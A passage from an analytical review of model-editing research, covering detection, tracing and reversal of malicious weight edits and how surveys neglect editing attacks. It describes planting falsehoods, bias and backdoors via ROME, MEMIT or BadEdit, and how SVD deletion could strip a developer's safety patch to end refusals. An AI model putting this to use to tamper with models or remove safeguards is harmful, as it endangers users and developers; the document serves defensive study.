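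The average F1 score was 0.745 out of 1, and the best classifier was wrong 13.82% of the time. Li and colleagues consider these results promising but not good enough to deal with malicious edits.

Their classifiers may have learned to recognise the topic of a question instead of the type of edit. The factual updates concern topics such as which office a politician held, while the harmful edits answer questions like "What do you think of me?" A classifier could separate these without detecting any trace of editing. The results for UnKE on GPT-2 XL support this suspicion. The edited model gave the new answer only 1.4% of the time, the same as before editing, yet one classifier still scored 0.809. Li and colleagues think that failed edits leave traces in the model, which is possible, but the questions alone would give a classifier a lot of information about the type of edit.

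Unedited questions were the hardest to identify, which fits this explanation because Li and colleagues chose them to match the topics of the edits. When they trained the two best classifiers on one editing method and tested them on another, the F1 scores for unedited questions were only 0.34 and 0.56. The classifiers also made many errors on unedited models, a serious problem for a tool meant to warn users.

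The benchmark also leaves out the hardest case, a false fact that looks like a routine update. An edit that changes a medicine's dose could be a correction or an attack, and someone would have to look up the right dose to tell which.

### Tracing an edit from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* presents EditScope, a tracing method that removes the need for a list of suspect facts. It is designed to recover the planted answer directly from the edited matrix.

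The team made 600 different edits, each in its own copy of the matrix. They put the copies into the model one at a time, always with the same five meaningless tokens as input, and trained other weights in the same layer until the model produced the answer planted in each copy. After this training, the model should also produce the planted answer for an edited matrix that was not used in training.

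For ROME edits, EditScope identified the planted answer 99.4% of the time on GPT-2 XL, 96.5% on Llama 3 and 91.2% on Qwen2.5. Accuracy was still at least 87% when the edits involved kinds of facts missing from the training set. It was over 99% on MEND edits and 91% on MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5, but only 66% on MEMIT edits to Mistral and below 3% on AlphaEdit edits. The EditScope paper suggests that AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant in the weights, so an attacker who wanted to avoid tracing would have a good reason to choose it.

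If EditScope produces the planted answer, such as "Paris", an investigator still doesn't know which subject the attacker linked to it. A second classifier predicts the kind of fact, such as a location or an occupation. Choosing among 30 kinds, it was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL but only 27% on Llama 3. The team did not try to recover the subject.

The paper describes a defender who has no access to the original weights, but the team made its training edits on clean copies of the model. A defender with a clean copy could usually just compare the files. Without a clean copy, the defender would have to make the training edits on a model that already contains the attacker's edit, or on a related model, and the main experiments don't show how well that works.

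### Removing an edit without the original

The same paper's reversal method requires no training. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on.

Here each u and v is a vector of length one, and σ is the size of the piece. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix, which has to be large to override what the model learned in training. The edit should therefore lie mostly in the largest pieces, so the method deletes the k largest.

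For example, suppose the original matrix is the 2×2 identity, and the edit adds 9 to the top-left entry:

W′ = [[10, 0], [0, 1]].

The largest piece is [[10, 0], [0, 0]], and deleting it leaves [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. This removes both the 9 that the edit added and the 1 that was there before. The loss matters less in a real matrix, which has thousands of pieces, but deleting an edit this way still doesn't guarantee the old answer's return.

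The table shows the best results for ROME edits, as percentages of 310 edited facts. The team compared only the next token of each answer.

| Model | Pieces deleted | Original answer restored | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

The method did worst on Qwen2.5, the newest of the four models. In one case, Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series after the reversal. The side effects seem small. On six tests of language and knowledge, Llama 3 did about as well after the reversal as it had with the edit in place.

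Other editing methods were harder to reverse. The best results for MEMIT were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. AlphaEdit reached 81% on GPT-2 XL and 64% on Llama 3, but only after the team deleted 475 and 2,162 pieces, respectively. The team chose how many pieces to delete by checking the results against the original model's answers, which a real defender wouldn't have. This hardly matters for ROME, because deleting 15 pieces works nearly as well as the best choice on all four models, but a defender would have little idea how many to delete for AlphaEdit.

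The method can also help show whether anyone has edited a model. The team deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 Wikipedia passages. GPT-J averaged 2.46 continuations with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. For Llama 3, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. The test requires no list of facts, but these averages don't show how often it would misjudge an individual model.

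### Removing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest pieces removes good edits along with bad ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to remove only the edits that a defender has identified as harmful.

Their method keeps the largest pieces but weakens parts of them. Each entry of the vectors u and v gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. A gate near 1 leaves the entry almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 nearly erases it. The method then rescales each vector to its original length and adjusts the gates to achieve two aims:

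- For the facts to be reversed, the model's answers should match those it gives when the largest pieces are deleted. This stands in for the original model, which the defender doesn't have.
- The change should act mainly at the last token of the subject's name, where ROME and similar methods write their edits, and should disturb the other words in the prompt as little as possible.

The team put 100 edits into each model and then tried to reverse 50 of them. They compared deleting the largest pieces, using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back, and their own selective method. In the table, "others kept" is the percentage of answers about the other 50 facts that stayed the same, and "restored" is the percentage of answers about the chosen facts that matched the original model's.

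| Model and edits | Deletion: others kept | Editing back: others kept | Selective: others kept | Editing back: restored | Selective: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ROME, CounterFact | 31 | 94 | 90 | 81 | 84 |
| Mistral, ROME, zsRE | 37 | 77 | 93 | 97 | 95 |
| Mistral, MEMIT, CounterFact | 25 | 84 | 70 | 65 | 62 |
| Mistral, MEMIT, zsRE | 23 | 56 | 85 | 98 | 97 |
| Llama 3, ROME, CounterFact | 31 | 91 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
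| Llama 3, ROME, zsRE | 4 | 86 | 87 | 61 | 73 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT, CounterFact | 24 | 77 | 55 | 59 | 59 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT, zsRE | 4 | 47 | 49 | 38 | 47 |

Deletion kept almost none of the other edits. Its figures are about the same as the rate at which the edited and original models agree anyway (for example, 28% for Llama 3 with ROME on CounterFact).

Selective removal is clearly better than deletion, but its advantage over editing the facts back depends on the dataset. Compared with editing back, it kept more of the other edits on zsRE but fewer on CounterFact, where the two approaches restored the original answers about equally often. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the zsRE results. Both approaches did poorly on MEMIT edits to Llama 3, probably because MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers. The figures are averages of only two runs, so small differences mean little. On general tests,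 a Llama 3 model with MEMIT edits did about as well after selective removal as before.

The biggest limitation is that the defender must already know which edits to remove. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on existing detection methods to find the edits, but they did not test how detection errors would affect the result. With hundreds of false alarms, a defender would apply the reversal to many facts that nobody had edited.

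### Reversing in-context edits

In-context edits leave no trace in the weights, and the user may never see the altered prompt. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, detected IKE edits using only the ten highest next-token probabilities, with F1 scores between 82.8 and 86.5 on three models. However, their unedited prompts contained only the question, while the edited ones also included hundreds of words of examples. So the classifier may have learned to detect any added text, including accurate documents from a search tool.

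Specially trained tokens placed between the hidden text and the question can reverse the edits by making the model ignore the hidden text. With ten of these tokens, Llama 3.1 returned to its original answer 84.4% of the time on average, compared with 0.6% without them. But the tokens also changed 9 to 15% of answers when there was no edit to reverse.

These tokens are vectors that don't correspond to any real word, so a user can't type them. Ordinary tokens worked up to 78.6% of the time on GPT-2 XL but less than 1% of the time on Llama 3.1. It's unclear who would use the method, because the users who need protection can't insert the vectors, and the company running the model can insert them but could also read the full prompt. The method would be most useful to a company that suspects someone is altering messages before they arrive.

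*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) applies a similar idea to edits in the weights. Its method, MEMENTO, learns a reusable addition to the prompt, meant to bring back the original answer without changing the edited model.

### What a defender needs

| Defence | Access needed | Must know the editing method? | Needs a list of facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing files | downloaded and original weights | no | no |
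| Detecting edited facts | hidden states or output probabilities | yes | yes |
| Identifying edit types | hidden states, or answers and output probabilities | not always | yes |
| EditScope | weights, plus hundreds of sample edits | yes | no |
| Deleting the largest pieces | weights | partly | no |
| Selective removal | weights | partly | yes, the edits to remove |
| Reversing in-context edits | ability to add vectors to the input | yes | no |

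"Partly" means the defender must know which matrices to treat and roughly how many pieces to delete or adjust, and both depend on the editing method.

EditScope and deleting the largest pieces, neither of which needs a list of facts, work fairly well against ROME but struggle with AlphaEdit. Someone who downloads a model with no specific suspicion and no access to the original weights therefore has no reliable way to find a careful attacker's edit. The risk is more manageable once a user notices a specific wrong answer, because they can check that fact and try to reverse the edit.

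### Whether the same tools could remove safety patches

None of the reversal methods depends on whether an edit was harmful, so a tool that removes an attacker's edit could also remove a developer's safety patch. Nobody seems to have tested this. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* and the paper by Jiang and colleagues both use only factual edits. Jiang and colleagues note that their work could have harmful uses, but the only risk they mention is what it might reveal about how models store edits.

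Some safety patches can probably be reversed. EVA writes its refusals with MEMIT's formula, and deleting the largest components of the edited weights restored the original answer for 55 to 75% of single MEMIT edits. The effect on DINM is harder to predict because DINM briefly fine-tunes a matrix, and its changes may not be concentrated in the largest components.

Removing a safety patch may also be easier than removing a planted falsehood. A hospital that finds a wrong dose in a model's answer needs to restore the exact original answer, and may not know whether it has succeeded. An attacker only needs the model to stop refusing, so they can delete a few pieces, try a harmful request, and delete more if the model still refuses.

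Reversing a safety patch adds little risk if the unpatched version is still available, because an attacker can use that instead. An attacker can also try to undo the patch by fine-tuning. Reversal would matter most for a developer who patches a model before its first release and never publishes the earlier weights.

Users could also remove a patch by accident. A cautious company might delete the largest pieces from every model it downloads, in case someone has tampered with the model. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, deletion removed nearly all the edits the team wanted to keep, so the company could lose its protection against jailbreaks without noticing. Removing edits selectively would be safer, and developers could publish a list of their patches for users to test afterwards.

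A developer could try to make repairs harder to remove by using a method like AlphaEdit, which spreads its changes more thinly through the weights. But an attacker can use the same method to insert a falsehood, which may then be harder to find and undo.

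## How evenly the reviews weigh the two uses

Of the nine reviews compared below, five cite more research on using model editing to make models safer than on using it to attack them, and none cites more research on attacks. This imbalance can mislead newcomers, who often start with a review and will probably assume that it covers the risks of editing as thoroughly as the benefits.

### Choosing and comparing the reviews

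Four of the nine are the reviews by Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Salehoof and colleagues, and the Full Stack team. The other five are more varied:

- Mazzia and colleagues, all at Amazon, wrote a general review of editing in neural networks, including networks that classify images.
- Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Editing the Mind of Giants*, reviewed the damage that editing does by accident.
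- Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, reviewed how models store, use and update knowledge, with editing as one application.
- Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi (2025), in *Editing Across Languages*, reviewed editing in models that work in several languages.
- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, reviewed mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour) as a way to improve models.

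The selection includes general and specialised reviews from every year since 2023. It isn't a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for other reviews. The nine reviews are also not fully independent, because Ningyu Zhang is an author of three of them. The selection excludes a well-known 2023 paper by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues, "Editing Large Language Models: Problems, Methods, and Opportunities", because it is mainly a benchmark study, as Mazzia and colleagues also describe it.

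This section compares the reviews by when they came out, where they mention misuse, how many papers they cite on each use, whether they report how well each use works, and whether they cover countermeasures.

"Safety repair" here means editing a model to remove toxic, biased or private content. Ordinary factual updates don't count, because if they did, nearly every editing paper would qualify. An attack has to be deliberate, so accidental damage doesn't count. The numbers cover only papers that the reviews cite where they discuss the use in question. For the interpretability review, they cover only methods that permanently change the weights.

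The dates and locations are matters of record, but the counts depend partly on judgement about which papers belong under each heading. Where a count says "or more", it is a minimum.

| Review | Date | Where misuse of editing appears | Safety-repair papers | Attack papers | Results reported | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | future directions | 2 | 0 | neither use | a proposal only |
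| Mazzia and colleagues | 2023, later revised | closing section on future directions and risks | 0 | 0 | neither use | a proposal only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | one sentence on applications | 4 or more | 1 | repair, with figures | none |
| Mengru Wang and colleagues | 2024 | ethics statement, in general terms | 4 | 0 | repair, in general terms | one sentence on access and regulation |
| Hsueh and colleagues | 2024 | nowhere | 0 | 0 | neither use | none |
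| Durrani and colleagues | 2025 | nowhere | 0 | 0 | neither use | none |
| Salehoof and colleagues | 2025 | two sentences | 2 or more | 0 | repair, by the usual measures | a proposal only |
| Full Stack team | 2025 | own passage, a table and future directions | 4 | 4 | neither use | a mistaken claim that none exist |
| Hengyuan Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | not in the discussion or future directions | 7 or more | 0 | repair, in general terms | none |

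The Full Stack row follows the reviewers' own classification, which is wrong about two papers, DEPN and the study of accidental damage. With those two corrected, the count is four repair papers and three attack papers.

Zhang and colleagues, Salehoof and colleagues, Mengru Wang and colleagues, and Hengyuan Zhang and colleagues weigh the two uses unevenly. They recommend editing as a way to make models safer and cite research to support this, but say little or nothing about attacks. Wang and colleagues do this to a lesser extent. Hsueh and colleagues and Durrani and colleagues are even in one sense, because they cite nothing on either use.

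The counts may even understate the problem, because none of the nine reviews gives a success rate for an editing attack.

### Warnings without evidence

Mazzia and colleagues give one of the clearest warnings. In a closing paragraph of about 140 words, they write that malicious actors could use editing to put backdoors and other hidden behaviour into a model. They think the danger is greater when a method changes the weights without making clear what it has changed. They call for "edit verification" techniques and standard ways to audit and certify edited models. Youssef's group has since worked on detecting edits.

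However, the paragraph doesn't cite any attacks, so a reader can't tell whether anyone has tried one. Shortly before the warning, the reviewers suggest "ethical editing" to correct biases and remove harmful tendencies, also without citing a source. They treat the two uses equally only in that they give no evidence for either.

They also present editing in general too favorably. They write that MEMIT needs "only a few minutes" to update a model with thousands of facts, but the MEMIT paper reports 7.4 hours for 10,000 facts, or about 44 minutes per thousand.

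Mengru Wang and colleagues bring up misuse only in their ethics statement, which doesn't mention editing. They first anticipate "no ethical or societal implications", then acknowledge in the next sentence that people might exploit the internal mechanisms of language models for malicious purposes. They believe that access controls, together with legislation, can prevent this, but access controls are little help once people have downloaded a model's weights.

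In the main text, the same reviewers present editing as a promising way to make models more trustworthy. One of their four examples is DINM, which Mengru Wang helped invent. They write that DINM identifies toxic regions in a model and erases them. In the DINM paper, this was only a hypothesis with little evidence, but a reader of the review would think it was settled.

The reviews are more careful about side effects. They note that edited knowledge often fails to carry over to multi-step questions and that editing can harm a model's general abilities, and they cite several studies for each point.

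### Accidental damage

Hsueh and colleagues' review of the "pitfalls" of editing covers only problems caused by well-intentioned edits, not attacks, but it does so in more detail than most reviews. They compare editing methods on GPT-J, mostly using figures from earlier studies and running some tests themselves to fill the gaps.

In one test from Yao and colleagues' benchmark, the question refers to the edited subject by another name. Models edited with ROME gave the new answer only 37.4% of the time, compared with 88.8% for IKE. In another test, researchers change several linked facts and then ask a question that depends on the whole chain. Models answered at most 9.2% of these questions correctly, whichever editing method was used.

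Edits also affected unrelated answers. When the prompt repeated an edited fact before an unrelated question, a model edited with ROME kept its original answer 50.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% for MEMIT and 9.5% for fine-tuning.

Hsueh and colleagues then tested models' general abilities after 10 to 40 edits. Models edited with ROME got worse after 10 edits, while those edited with MEMIT remained stable at 40. GRACE and SERAC, which keep their edits outside the original weights, caused no loss. For GRACE, the reviewers suggest this may be because the test questions were so different from the edits that the model never retrieved the edits.

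These results also matter for misuse, although the reviewers don't discuss this. A planted falsehood is less useful to an attacker if it fails when the subject is called by another name, or if it doesn't affect linked answers. Changes to unrelated answers could also reveal an attack. The review cites evidence that edited models return more easily to their old answers about popular facts, which suggests that falsehoods about well-known subjects may be harder to maintain.

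Hengyuan Zhang and colleagues also take accidental damage seriously and propose a minimum standard for testing any change to a model's internals. For a change meant to improve safety, researchers should measure how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often attacks succeed, and check that it still answers harmless requests. For a factual edit, they should measure success, locality and fluency.

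This standard is sensible, and it would have revealed DINM's failure on harmless requests to Llama 3. But it doesn't cover whether someone could use the same method to cause harm, or whether anyone could detect or undo the change.

This is easy to miss in the review by Hengyuan Zhang and colleagues because they group applications under "Improve Alignment", "Improve Capability" and "Improve Efficiency", and an edit meant to make a model worse does not obviously fit under any of these. Salehoof and colleagues created a similar problem by defining social editing as the removal of harm.

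### What editing in several languages means for safety

Durrani and colleagues look at whether an edit made in one language also works in others, and find that it often doesn't. Edits transfer best between related languages, such as English and Spanish, and edits made in English usually transfer better than those made in Arabic or Chinese. Larger models do better, but no method works consistently across all languages. Most of the reviewed studies test only widely used languages.

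The reviewers treat this as an obstacle to keeping facts up to date, but it could also be a safety problem, for both repairs and attacks. If a repair made in English doesn't carry over, people who use the model in Urdu or Swahili remain exposed to the behaviour that the developer thought it had fixed. Dong and colleagues found that DINM did much worse in Bengali and Hindi on most models. People who test the model only in English might also miss a harmful edit made in a less widely used language. This second possibility is an inference from the transfer results, and Durrani and colleagues cite no study that tests it.

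The review states, "[We] do not foresee any direct ethical concerns". This is fair for the review itself, since summarising published papers harms nobody, but less convincing for the methods it describes. The review would have been more useful to developers with a sentence about testing edited models in every language they support.

### Whether the early reviews came too soon

The reviews by Wang and colleagues and by Mazzia and colleagues were first published in 2023. *BadEdit* and the study of editing attacks by Chen and colleagues came out in 2024. If timing were the main explanation, reviewers should have started to cover attacks once the 2024 papers were available.

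Among the reviews outside general AI safety, by contrast, the two oldest contain the fullest warnings about misuse. Durrani and colleagues presented their review at EMNLP, a major conference, in November 2025 and didn't mention misuse. Hengyuan Zhang and colleagues published theirs in July 2026 and left misuse out of their discussion of challenges and future directions.

The current version of the review by Mazzia and colleagues cites work from 2024, so they may have added or strengthened their warning after the attack papers appeared. Timing would then explain their review somewhat better, but it wouldn't explain why later reviewers left out misuse.

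Timing explains why the 2023 reviewers cite no attack experiments. It also partly excuses Hsueh and colleagues and Mengru Wang and colleagues, who had few to choose from in 2024. But reviewers didn't need an experiment to mention the risk. The papers that introduced MEND and ROME, which nearly every reviewer of editing discusses, already warned of it.

### Whether the reviews are too narrow to cover misuse

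A reviewer comparing editing methods can reasonably leave some topics to others. If limited scope explains the gap, narrow reviews should omit both safety repair and attacks, and broad reviews should include both.

Scope could explain the balance in three of the nine reviews. Those by Hsueh et al. and Durrani et al. have narrow topics and cite nothing on either use, while the Full Stack review has a very broad topic and covers both. Scope doesn't explain the reviews that lean towards repair. If a review's scope includes edits that make a model less toxic, it's hard to see why it would exclude edits that make a model more toxic.

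Lack of space isn't a good explanation either, because papers on much narrower topics include a warning. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) is about why models break down after many edits. Its ethics statement warns that people could use editing to put harmful or misleading information into a model, and advises against deploying the method without safeguards and oversight.

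*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), another methods paper, has a short appendix on risks. It covers the deliberate insertion of false information as well as accidents, such as a model applying an edit too widely. The researchers also describe their own precautions, such as replacing the real people named in one dataset's new answers with fictional ones. They recommend that anyone who deploys an editing system verify edits and monitor the results.

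Neither passage cites an attack, so they don't replace a proper discussion, but they show that a basic warning takes only a sentence or two.

Peer review can also change a review's scope before publication. Durrani and colleagues thank their peer reviewers for comments that helped them add material on model collapse, repeated edits and neighbouring fields. A peer reviewer could just as easily have asked for a paragraph on misuse.

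### Whether reviewers who build editing tools play down attacks

People who build editing tools may want to present them favorably. If this explains the imbalance, reviewers who build these tools should say less about attacks than reviewers who don't.

Zhang and colleagues are the obvious case to test because they released the EasyEdit toolkit. *ALOE* (2026), a paper on a newer editing method, lists Ningyu Zhang, Yunzhi Yao, Peng Wang and Bozhong Tian as authors in its references for both the toolkit and the review. The first three also co-wrote the review by Mengru Wang and colleagues.

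These two reviews do lean towards repair, but their coverage of attacks isn't unusually sparse. Of the nine reviews, only the Full Stack review and the one by Zhang and colleagues cite any attack papers. The reviews by Hsueh and colleagues and by Durrani and colleagues, which present no editing method of their own, cite no attack papers.

The toolkit's builders have also written about the drawbacks of editing. Ningyu Zhang and Yunzhi Yao co-wrote a 2024 paper on how editing creates conflicts between facts and distorts a model's other knowledge. Hsueh and colleagues take several of their tests from that paper.

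An interest in tools may explain some of the optimism about repair, such as the overconfident description of DINM, but it doesn't explain why reviewers leave out attacks. This is a weak test, though, because the main evidence comes from one research group.

### Whether security reviews cover the attacks instead

Attack research may belong to a different literature. If so, reviews of AI safety and security should describe editing attacks well, with evidence and countermeasures, and readers interested in the risks could read those reviews instead.

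Some of these reviews fill the gap. The Full Stack team describes several attacks, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, goes further by testing one of them. But the coverage isn't reliable. The Full Stack team made several errors, and *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models*, where readers would expect to learn how editing can spread misinformation, has only a brief caution about attacks.

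A division of labour also works only if readers know that the other half exists. Of the eight reviews besides the Full Stack one, only Zhang and colleagues' cites an editing attack. Someone who learns about editing from Durrani and colleagues has no reason to look for security research on it. Adding one sentence with two references would solve this.

None of the four explanations accounts for the reviewers who recommend editing for safety and leave out attacks. A simpler possibility is that reviewers build on earlier reviews and look for technical gaps to fill. Durrani and colleagues justify their review by saying that earlier ones ignored other languages. Hengyuan Zhang and colleagues say that earlier ones defined methods too vaguely and covered too few applications. Neither team lists misuse as a missing topic. Hsueh and colleagues took their mathematical notation from the review by Mazzia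 and colleagues but included no warning, although the current version of that review has a clear one. Nine reviews can't prove this explanation, but it fits the table better than the others do.

### A fair entry for one method

ROME is a useful example because researchers have tested it both as a safety repair and as an attack. The reviews describe it very differently. Mazzia and colleagues explain how it works and say that it performs about as well as other editors, but don't connect it with any particular misuse. The Full Stack review marks it "yes" under attack, backdoor and defence. Durrani and colleagues rate methods with ticks and crosses, and give ROME a tick for locality. That tick is hard to reconcile with the results collected by Hsueh and colleagues, in which ROME changed about half of the unrelated answers in one test.

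A fair entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry for ROME |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Changing one stored fact about a named subject. |
| Success at installing facts | On GPT-2 XL, 100% of edits worked and 96.4% of rewordings gave the new answer; the test used false facts (Meng and colleagues). Under stricter marking, success was 55.5% to 87.7% on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Yang and colleagues). |
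| Evidence for safety repair | A Llama 2 model gave the requested "I don't know" reply to 85.0% of questions about private data, but about half of its other answers changed (Zhang and colleagues). ROME needs a named subject, so it doesn't suit most detoxification. |
| Known misuse and evidence | Misinformation: models gave planted common-sense falsehoods 73.6% of the time when asked directly and 48.6% when asked in other words. Bias: stereotyped answers about gender rose from 34.4% to 92.8%, but reached only 49.6% on reworded questions (both from Chen and colleagues). Unethical agent behaviour: effective on small open-weight models (Huang and colleagues). One public demonstration, PoisonGPT. No documented malicious use outside research. |
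| Side effects | After one edit, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 78.1% to 75.4% (Meng and colleagues). General abilities declined after ten edits to GPT-J (Hsueh and colleagues). Edits often fail to carry over to other languages (Durrani and colleagues). |
| Countermeasures | Comparing the file with the original reveals the change. Without the original, EditScope identified 91.2% to 99.4% of planted answers on three models, and deleting the largest pieces of the edited matrix restored 62.9% to 94.5% of original answers on four. Checking facts one by one produces many false alarms. |
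| Main gap | Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. |

The success rates for installing facts have their own row because they are evidence for both uses. Listing them only under repair or only under attack would make ROME look safer or more dangerous than it is.

The entry also reports the weaker results alongside the stronger ones. If it gave only the 92.8% for bias and omitted the 49.6% for reworded questions, the attack would look almost twice as reliable as it was on those questions. The privacy repair would look like a success if the entry left out the damage to other answers.

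A reviewer could start the row on misuse with the three categories of risk in *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing*. Its definition of misinformation includes outdated facts as well as invented ones. This breadth is useful because a maintainer who installs an old drug guideline by mistake produces the same wrong answer as an attacker who does it on purpose. The scheme has no separate category for backdoors, so a reviewer would need to add one.

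ROME's entry has no backdoor result, even though the Full Stack table lists "yes". The well-known success rates of nearly 100% belong to *BadEdit*, a separate method, and crediting them to ROME would be misleading.

An entry like this takes less than a page and requires no new experiments. For a less studied method, several rows would be empty, and the reviewer should say so. Under this format, Full Stack would have had to cite a study for each "yes" it gave AlphaEdit or write "no evidence found".
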